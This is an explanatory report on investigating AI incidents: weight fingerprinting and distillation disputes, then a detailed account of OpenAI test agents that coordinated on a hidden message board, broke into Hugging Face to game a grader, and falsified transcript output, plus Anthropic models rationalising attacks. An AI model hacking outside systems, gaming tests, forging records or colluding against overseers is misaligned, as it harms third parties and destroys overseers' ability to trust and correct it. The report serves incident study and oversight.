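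Much of the remaining doubt is about what people knew, and outsiders can reduce it only by questioning those people. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows more of this than the other companies have publicly described. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The first phase lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR could ask employees who at Anthropic had seen warning signs before July 23, which the transcripts alone would not reveal.

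## Stolen, leaked and copied models

Employees, contractors and outside testers mostly use a model on machines that the developer or a partner controls, so somebody has a record of what they did. The developer has no such record once a copy of the weights runs elsewhere, because calls to the copy don't go through the developer's servers.

Investigators who suspect that a model was stolen, leaked or copied have to find out whether it came from a particular developer, how it got out, and who is using it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If a criminal's server contains a developer's unreleased model, for example, a hacker may have stolen it, an employee may have sold it, or a customer may have posted it online.

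### Comparing the weights

The most reliable way to recognise a model requires a copy of the suspect model's weights, which investigators might get from a seized server or a public download. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, and chance determines which unit does which job. A second training run from new random numbers puts the jobs in a different order, even with the same data. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) adjusts the units but normally keeps them in the same order.

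The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model comes from the other, each unit pairs with the one in the same position, whereas the pairing between unrelated models is a random shuffle. Zhu and colleagues calculate how likely a random shuffle is to match the original order as closely as the observed pairing does, and combine the results from all layers.

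The researchers compared 21 public models of the same design, 210 pairs in all, 69 of them related. The test identified all 69, with probabilities of coincidence too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train the original. They also trained two models by the same method on the same data, changing only the starting numbers and the order of the data, and the test did not identify them as related.

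A thief can defeat this simple version by shuffling the units without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that pairs the units twice, using two sets of numbers that any such shuffle should rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It recognised every pair of related models, and still worked after the researchers had retrained a layer from scratch. It also works on pruned models, which have been made smaller by removing parts. Its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like what chance would produce.

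A positive result shows that two models have a common origin. It doesn't show which came first or whether anyone had permission to copy.

### Secret prompts

Investigators can often only query the suspect model, for example through a website that offers it as a service. A developer can prepare for this by training its model, before anyone else gets a copy, to give particular answers to secret prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) take an ordinary-looking prompt and look at the words the model is likely to answer with. They set aside the most likely words, which together make up about 80 percent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. This produces a sensible but uncommon answer, which they train the model to give. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it the secret prompts and counts the matching answers.

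Nasery and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give secret answers to 24,576 prompts, without much loss of performance. A model trained on 1,024 such prompts still gave 77 percent of the secret answers after they fine-tuned it on other data.

Other researchers found the method much more fragile. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues tried it on three models in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), and in almost every case could no longer detect the prompts after fine-tuning. Setting half of the weights to zero also made the prompts undetectable. Part of the difference may be that they used models already trained to follow instructions, while Nasery and colleagues started from a base model without this training. In a test in *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024), matches fell from 100 percent to below 10 percent when the host added a style instruction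 such as "talk like a pirate". A different training option brought matches back to about 90 percent, but the model then followed other instructions less reliably.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a newer method that recovers the owner's signature from a model's answers to many natural questions. In its own experiments, the signature survived fine-tuning, pruning, compression and merging with other models. Such routine changes are easier to survive than a thief's deliberate attempt to remove the signature. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), a malicious model host could defeat ten recently proposed schemes.

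### What a set of matches proves

Suppose a developer has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives the secret answer to each 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. There are 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten, so the chance of exactly five matches is 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5. Adding the much smaller chances of six to ten matches gives about 2.4 in 100 million, so a developer that finds five matches can practically rule out coincidence.

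The result depends heavily on the 1 percent figure. Nasery and colleagues' secret answers had an average probability of 1.4 percent before training, which would raise the result to about 13 in 100 million. But they measured this on their own model, and another model might give some of the answers more often. Their method guarantees only that an unrelated model will match the random choice among three words no more than a third of the time. At that rate, it would match five or more of ten prompts 21 percent of the time. A developer relying on the guarantee therefore needs hundreds of prompts.

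Even when a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, it can have other explanations. If the list of prompts leaks, someone can train the secret answers into any model, which will then match perfectly without containing any of the developer's weights. A thief who has the list can also block the prompts, so that a stolen model matches none of them. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a prompt becomes public and therefore useless after the developer uses it once.

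Distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs, also means that a match doesn't prove someone took the weights. Someone who collects millions of answers about programming will almost certainly never send the secret prompts, so the distilled copy won't match. But if the secret prompts and answers end up in the training data, the copy may match even though nobody took the weights.

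Gloaguen and colleagues point out that someone could also put a fingerprint into somebody else's model and then falsely claim to own it. They expect a court to want further evidence of who trained the model, such as records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills.

### Comparing outputs

A developer that made no preparations can still compare the suspect model's answers with those of its own model. Similarity alone is poor evidence of copying, because models from different developers often give similar answers. Related models can also give dissimilar answers. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, some independently trained models' predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though CodeLlama was derived from Llama 2.

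*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether one model derives from another by comparing how their answers change when a question is misspelt. A derived model should react to a particular misspelling much as its parent does. The test uses the beginnings of four programming tasks and four misspelt versions of each, made by swapping neighbouring characters in five words. Both models receive all 20 texts, including the originals, ten times each, which makes 200 answers per model. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content. The test then compares how each misspelling shifts the two models' answers, after subtracting each model's average shift.

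The test recognised 40 percent of the derived models, which included fine-tuned and compressed versions, when its threshold was set to falsely flag 1 percent of unrelated models. A method that examines the models' internals recognised 63 percent on the same benchmark. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this kind of gap to the fact that outputs are random while weights are stable.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models on a download site come from stolen weights. The test would flag about four of these and about ten of the others. It can help investigators decide which models to examine more closely, but a match alone can't support an accusation.

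### Watermarks trained into the weights

A provider can watermark text by changing how its software picks each word, but a thief can avoid the watermark by running the weights with different software. Gloaguen and colleagues instead train the watermark into the weights and confine it to one kind of text, which is French in their main experiments. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the division changes depending on the preceding words. The model learns to prefer green words when it answers French prompts. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 1,000 questions in French and counts the green words in its answers.

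The signal in a single answer may be too faint to notice. Suppose that half the words would be green by chance, and that 51 percent of the marked model's words are green. A 200-word answer would then have about two extra green words. Over 1,000 such answers, the excess would be about 2,000 words, nearly nine standard deviations above what chance predicts.

The researchers detected the watermark under all 25 common conditions they tried and against five targeted attempts to remove it. Each test cost about $0.20. They used three models with at most 8 billion parameters each, far fewer than the most capable models have. A thief who knew that French was the key could refuse to answer questions in French. A chatbot company would lose some customers by doing this, but a criminal who only wants to break into servers would lose very little.

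| Method | What the investigator needs | After fine-tuning, compression or merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Copies of both models | Survives long fine-tuning and pruning, and can find layers that a hybrid model took from another | Treats the copy as unrelated |
| Secret prompts | Prompts trained in beforehand, and a suspect that answers questions | Results range from good survival to complete loss | Usually gone, unless the prompts entered the copier's data |
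| Comparing outputs | Answers from both models | Finds a minority of fine-tuned and compressed versions; merging may blur the result | May find a resemblance, but can't show that anyone took the weights |
| Trained-in watermark | A watermark trained in beforehand, and about 1,000 suitable answers | Survived fine-tuning and compression in tests; merging is less certain | Might pass to a copy trained on enough marked text |

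All the methods except weight comparison need answers from the suspect model, often hundreds. Investigators can get these from a public chatbot, but an agent that breaks into a server won't answer their questions. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer replied to comments, so a developer could have tested it by posting a few secret prompts in the comments. If an agent never replies, investigators may be unable to test its model until the police seize the machine it runs on.

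### Tracing the way out

Once investigators have recognised the model, they can try to find out when its weights left the company. The storage system's access log shows which accounts opened the weight files, and network records show how much data was sent and where. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 35 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter. A transfer of that size to an unfamiliar address should stand out, but a patient thief can send the files in small pieces, and an employee can carry them out on a disk. If the copy surfaces a year later, the company may also have deleted the logs.

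A developer that shares its weights with several customers can train different secret prompts into each copy, so that it can tell which customer received a leaked copy. Two customers who want to leak the model could hide these prompts by comparing their copies' answers and withholding any that differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each prompt to a random subset of the copies, which leaves some prompts in both. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, each prompt had a 24.3 percent chance of being in any one copy. With 2,048 prompts, three colluding customers would have about 29 in common, and wouldn't notice them because their copies would give the same answers. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of those 29. With more prompts, the researchers could nearly always identify at least one of the colluders.

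A marked copy identifies the customer, but not the person who leaked it. The customer may have sold it, an employee may have uploaded it, or a hacker may have taken it from the customer's servers. Investigators then need the customer's access logs and have to ask the same questions about its staff as they would about the developer's.

### Leaks, and the lack of a confirmed theft

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. Many researchers legitimately had the weights, so no one could tell who had passed on a copy just by recognising it as LLaMA.

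In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu-70B to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal model Mistral had supplied for early access (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). An employee of a business partner had made it public.

Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu-70B with Meta's Llama 2-70B and found them related. An investigator with only the public Llama weights to compare would have found a real match, but to Meta instead of Mistral. The comparison shows where the model's weights started, but Mistral had to confirm that the leaked version was its own.

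As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The well-known American prosecution of former Google engineer Linwei Ding concerned trade secrets about chips and data-centre systems, not model weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that developers would have to start investing immediately to protect their weights adequately if AI improved rapidly.

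### Disputes over distillation

Most of the recent public accusations concern distillation, in which the copier trains a new model on the original model's answers without ever having its weights. The copier can get those answers through customer accounts, so the original developer can log the copying as it happens but won't see how anyone uses the new model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its questions with ordinary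 traffic. Anthropic said the questions stood out because they were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on particular skills. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI had made similar allegations shortly before, in a February 12 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives that accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese companies were getting around its access restrictions through "third-party routers" and unauthorised resellers.

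In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign against it. In September, it accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba's campaign alone. Some of the laboratories had allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Semafor, 2026).

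The accused companies have said little in response. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), a CNN article, reported that DeepSeek had not yet commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations and that CNN had asked all three companies for comment on Anthropic's. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) about the June accusation. That article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Elon Musk called Anthropic itself "guilty" over its training data, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*, but neither his objection nor Tian's bears on whether the campaigns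 took place.

The traffic Anthropic describes is good evidence that somebody was collecting training data. Linking it to a particular company is harder, because proxies and resellers stand between the company and the accounts. The quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that one organisation was in control, but a reseller might also move all its customers to the newest model at once. Outsiders can't check the account records that would settle this. Even proof of a campaign would not show how much it contributed to the accused company's model.

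Distillation could also confuse the investigation of a later attack. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. If one of them broke into a hospital's network while calling itself Claude, Anthropic could truthfully say that the model was not its own. A comparison of weights would support that claim, and Anthropic's logs of the earlier copying might help identify the model's developer.

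### Testing the claim that "it was stolen"

A developer that blames an attack on stolen weights would have to show that:

- the attack used its model or a version derived from it;
- the model ran on machines outside its control, with no matching run in its own logs or those of its authorised hosts;
- a copy left without permission before the attack, according to dated access and transfer records; and
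- the copy that left is the one the attacker used, according to its version and any secret marks.

A fingerprint can show that an attack used a developer's model, but it cannot distinguish theft from an attack the developer ordered. The same fingerprint would appear if the developer had rented a server under a false name and run the attack there, or had given the weights to a contractor. A developer could also stage a theft. Records from before the attack are more useful for distinguishing these cases, particularly if someone other than the developer holds them, such as a cloud company's network logs or a police report.

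Dates can also disprove a claim that the attacker used a stolen copy. A stolen copy doesn't receive the developer's later updates, so a theft in April can't explain an attack in July by a version the developer finished in June. If the developer's logs contain the calls that drove the attack, the attacker used the developer's service, perhaps with a stolen password, rather than stolen weights. Whether a real theft would excuse the developer is a separate legal question.

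### An agent that copies its own weights

If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, the danger would be much the same as after a theft, because a working copy would be running beyond the developer's control. But the two events should leave different records. An outside thief first has to get in, so the logs may show a log-in from an unfamiliar machine, followed by a search for the files. An agent starts inside, in a run that somebody at the developer or a customer began. Its model writes the commands, so the transcript should contain the copying command just before the storage server logs it, whereas a thief who types the command leaves no such entry.

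Credentials don't reliably distinguish a human thief from an AI agent, because both can use stolen ones. OpenAI's agents, for example, accessed hundreds of secrets stored in the company's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

A thief might also get an agent to do the copying, through a customer account or instructions planted in something the agent reads. The command would appear in the transcript in the same way, so investigators would have to read further back to see whether anyone had asked for it. They would also need a version of the transcript that the agent couldn't edit, since an agent that can reach the weights may also be able to reach the logs.

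The copy's later activity could provide further evidence. Running a large model takes expensive hardware. A thief may own it or sell the weights to someone who does. An agent would have to rent hardware, break into somebody else's machines or find a person to help. A hosting company's payment and log-in records might show which of these happened.

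## Finding out why an agent acted

Investigators who have matched a harmful act to one run of an agent still have to explain why the agent did it. Somebody may have told it to. Its task or training may have encouraged the act, for example because the task had no permitted solution. Or the agent may have found a method that nobody intended. More than one of these explanations can be true. An agent rewarded for cheating during training may invent a new way to cheat when given an impossible task.

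Investigators can choose between these explanations using the agent's instructions and permissions, the log of its actions, its written reasoning, its messages to other agents, and reruns of the task with one condition changed. The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much they can learn from each, because outside researchers read the agents' transcripts and published their findings.

### Instructions, permissions and messages

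The best evidence of an order is the text the agent received, including the developer's standing instructions, the task, and everything the agent read while working. In the ExploitGym test, each agent had to attack a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, 2026) reports that the instructions specified one vulnerability to use and included a claim that any other approach would fail. This is strong evidence that the task itself contained no order to attack Hugging Face.

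The agents also received instructions from one another. About 1,200 of them found the message board on OpenAI's package server, Artifactory, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. One agent with an unusually large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random, nine had received work that started with this agent. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk's team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some agents may have treated a message on the board much like an instruction from a user.

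An investigator who finds an order in a transcript therefore has to find out who wrote it. The name on a message is weak evidence, since anyone on the board could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, which set off an action, and at least 19 agents later published keys for signing their messages. The reviewers looked for the command that had posted the message, which appears in the sender's own transcript. They also traced which agents had read the message, because it couldn't have influenced an agent that never saw it.

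An agent's permissions show what it could do, which may be much more than anyone intended. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for Artifactory so that they could download software. In May, agents used that credential to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. A check of permissions alone would have found nothing wrong, although nobody had intended the agents to talk to each other. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face clearly went beyond the agents' permissions, because they used other people's exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

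### Actions and written reasoning

An action log shows the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. Within hours of opening the main board on July 8, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task. They found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and broke into the company's servers on July 11. So the agents on the board could already produce the correct flags when the attack began. It is hard to tell from the log alone why they still went ahead with it.

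The agents' written reasoning offers an explanation. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they wrote that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and an agent could have scored full marks by submitting the calculated flag. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test but had not read the reasoning would probably never have thought of this motive.

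The reasoning a model writes while working is still a form of testimony. It may leave out what mattered most or give a plausible reason for a step the model would have taken anyway. Lemieux and Abouzeid use verbs such as "believed" and "sought" only to report what a model wrote, without claiming that it had a mental state, and this report uses them the same way.

A model's training also affects the value of its reasoning as evidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising visible reasoning made it less useful for monitoring. A model that has learned to keep certain thoughts out of its text may leave an innocent-looking transcript. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which makes the reasoning in this case somewhat more credible. However, OpenAI removed details of the main model's training and use from the reviewers' published report, so outsiders can't fully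 assess this.

Investigators can compare an agent's reasoning with actions that put it at a disadvantage. Agents who wrote about the strict grader also warned newcomers not to look at their calculated flags. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information about the scoring for the others. One with a very large budget left wrote that ending its run would help the team but give up its own chance, and other agents persuaded it to go ahead. This behaviour makes sense if the supposed grader really influenced the agents' actions, and would be odd if they had made it up as an excuse.

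The reasoning also suggests that the agents understood the limits of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task, but they based this on classifiers run over only 10 to 30 transcripts.

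At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, so the circumstances did not make every agent take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in.

### The review by METR and Redwood

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, along with the contents of the message board. They could not query the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for the data they wanted.

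The reviewers' first two visits show how much depends on who selects the transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether anything was missing, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched in more detail and traced six.

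For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. This time the reviewers found the exact command that produced 93 of 100 random messages, and a likely author for another six. They estimate that their final set covers a little over 90 percent of agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. They did not learn until this visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

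Other outside reviewers could use the same test whenever they have two sets of records that should match. The test is weaker here because OpenAI supplied both sets. It would reveal a transcript that OpenAI had left out, but not an event missing from both the transcripts and the board. Hugging Face's logs, which OpenAI did not control, provide a partial check for such omissions.

#### Altered records

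At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contain output that agents deliberately falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests like this. The agents' reasoning indicates that they wanted to deceive the automated grader and contains very little about deceiving people.

The reviewers also looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but a good enough forgery might be detectable only from records other than the transcript, such as the victim's logs.

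The falsification appears to have done limited damage to the evidence about motive. The agents falsified records of commands and their results, but the reviewers found no evidence that the agents had tried to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the grader. The agents seem to have assumed that the grader would not look at it. If future agents expect someone to read their reasoning, investigators will have less reason to trust it.

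#### AI analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens each, so the three reviewers could not read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the reviewers could only spot-check.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository with a harmless description, and the first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had another analyst check the case, it said the first may have overstated the problem, because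 other agents on the board had approved the change.

Such a bias distorts findings about motive more than a count of messages, because a sympathetic reading of the agent's reasons becomes part of the finding. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they did not notice it doing so. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation".

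The reviewers argue that they could not have covered this much material in the time without AI help, and they are surely right. But they could have reduced the risk by giving the same passages to another developer's model and personally reading those on which the two models disagreed.

#### Scope and redaction

OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the reviewers on the seven questions the review would cover. These excluded the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The review could therefore report the reasons that agents wrote down, but it could not investigate where the inclinations behind those reasons came from.

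OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The reviewers' private version contained more than 100 original excerpts of reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They had to paraphrase some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that some of their editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future.

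Critics said that a review is not independent if the company sets the questions, edits the report and decides whether the reviewers may return. They also objected to the lack of access to the main model and the use of a participating model to read the evidence. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the reviewers back and given them more data after they reported gaps.

The critics' case is strongest on the questions the agreement excluded, since readers can't learn from this report whether OpenAI's training caused the behaviour. On the questions it covered, the reviewers published their tests and described many of their own errors. They also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive, and they probably wouldn't have published that disagreement if OpenAI had dictated the findings.

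### Three accounts of the motive

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside reviewers all concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but they differ about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

In the account Schneier quotes, Hugging Face said the agent had inferred that the platform might host ExploitGym's models, datasets and reference solutions. Hugging Face presented this explanation as its own inference, and had to work mainly from traces of the attack. OpenAI, which had the transcripts, also described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

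The reviewers had an AI analyst classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
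| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analyst had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents. For about 30 percent, it chose solutions or other agents' records. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two main categories overlap, because an agent might read another agent's attempt either to copy the solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

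The agent that began the search for Hugging Face credentials was trying to open a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test with many of the same tasks. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers also wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs for its exact task. Both examples would fit OpenAI's account as well as the reviewers'.

The calculated flags support the reviewers' account, since an agent that has already calculated the right flag has little use for an answer key that contains it. But an agent that expected a strict grader might still have wanted a working example of the permitted attack. Many agents had concluded that no such attack existed for their task, which makes this motive less likely for them but doesn't rule it out for the rest.

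The agents' actions after they got in are further evidence. OpenAI reports that they downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file, among other things. Searching such files for scoring code and ignoring the solutions would support the reviewers' account, while the reverse would support OpenAI's. One leading agent had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, which suggests that it wanted something neither account puts first.

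A rerun in a closed copy of the environment could separate the two main accounts more directly:

| What the agents receive at the start | Expected result if they mainly want to understand the scorer | Expected result if they mainly want solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer's code, but no solutions | Far fewer attacks | Attacks continue |
| A permitted solution to a difficult task, but nothing about the scorer | Attacks continue | Far fewer attacks |

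If both changes reduced the attacks somewhat, the agents probably had mixed motives. Telling them that only the flag counted would be less informative, because an agent that had calculated the flag could then submit it and would have no reason to attack, whichever explanation was right.

### Pressure from the task and from training

Even a complete list of the agents' reasons would not explain why so many of them started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been correctly solved by any model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

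This is good evidence that the impossible or very difficult tasks mattered. But an agent that can't solve its task also works for longer, so it has more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. It could separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time by comparing agents that had worked equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

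It is also unclear how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, but only 22 percent of the tasks had gone unsolved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have cheated on some impossible tasks and been credited with solving them, since OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

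To examine the influence of training, OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that agents had been rewarded for similar behaviour. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. In another run, an agent had to set the time on a post but had no permitted way to do so. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

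OpenAI also measured how often agents probed systems outside their task during one of the training runs that led to the main model, and the rate rose as training went on. This fits the idea that training taught the model to look for forbidden routes, but the model was presumably also becoming more capable, and a more capable agent finds more routes. A stronger test would be to train a second copy without rewarding those cheats and give both copies the same tasks. This would be expensive, and only OpenAI could do it.

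### Reruns with one condition changed

Investigators can test whether a condition made a difference by rerunning the task many times, changing only that condition, and comparing how often the harmful act occurs. They can't learn this just by reading a transcript.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the software and system prompt of OpenAI's public coding product, the rate was less than 1 percent of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. This preliminary result suggests that the set-up has a very large effect, but OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together. To find out which mattered, it would need to test both prompts with both sets of software. The product's prompt might account for the whole effect, or it might work only with the product's software.

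Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a few harmless reruns prove little. If an agent does no harm in 20 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because an act with that probability would fail to appear in 20 runs about 5 percent of the time. An investigator who concluded from those runs that the problem was solved could be badly wrong about a model that performs thousands of tasks.

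The Hugging Face agents pose a further difficulty because they influenced each other. Many of the 700 that joined the attack did so after reading that another agent had found a way in, so their decisions were not independent. A proper rerun would have to start a whole group of agents with an empty message board, and the group would count as only one observation. If one agent happened not to find the Hugging Face credentials, the attack might never begin.

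A rerun may also fail to reproduce the original conditions for other reasons. The model may infer that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. A newer model's training data may include accounts of the incident. The original model may also be unavailable. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model, and told the reviewers that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented the most direct test of why the model had acted.

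#### Finding the step to change

When a run is long, investigators first have to decide which step to change. They could look for the earliest step at which a different action would have prevented the harm. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find such steps automatically. Its Who&When benchmark contained records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, but the right step in only 14.2 percent.

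Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The failures were also cases where a system did not complete its task, and a harmful act may need a different analysis. An agent that successfully breaks into a server may have made no error in its own task. Investigators would have to ask the model to identify the step at which the agent first went beyond what it was permitted to do.

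The METR and Redwood review is more recent evidence of what AI analysts can do. The analyst found the exact command behind 93 of 100 messages, which is impressive, but each command definitely existed and the reviewers could check the answer. To find the decisive step, the analyst would have to judge what would have happened without that step. If one agent posts a stolen credential and another uses it an hour later, posting it was decisive only if nobody else would soon have found a credential too. The analyst can propose a decisive step, but investigators need reruns to test the proposal.

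### Anthropic's second explanation

The explanation for an incident can depend heavily on whether investigators take a model's written reasoning at face value. In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on the set-up. It revised that account after deciding that the models' reasoning about being in a simulation was biased.

Lemieux and Abouzeid record two labels that Anthropic now uses. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting the evidence selectively to justify continuing, and "recklessness" means continuing even though harm is likely. They treat both labels as descriptions of patterns in the models' behavior, not as traits of the models.

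The two explanations differ on why a model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. A model that believed a false statement in its prompt that it had no internet access, and saw nothing to contradict it, made an understandable mistake. The conclusion looks more like an excuse if the model saw a real company's website, recent customer records and a working payment system, but mentioned only the one odd server name that suggested a simulation. To tell the difference, investigators have to list all the clues the model encountered, including those it never mentioned, and check whether it gave similar weight to clues for and against a simulation.

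Investigators could also rerun the exercises, replacing the false statement with one saying that the connection is live. If the model attacked just as often, its supposed belief in a simulation could not be the main explanation. If it nearly always stopped, the original statement would matter a great deal. Running a different model under the original conditions would show how much depended on the model. Investigators should do these reruns on a closed network that only looks like the internet, since one of the original incidents ended with a malicious software package on 15 outside machines.

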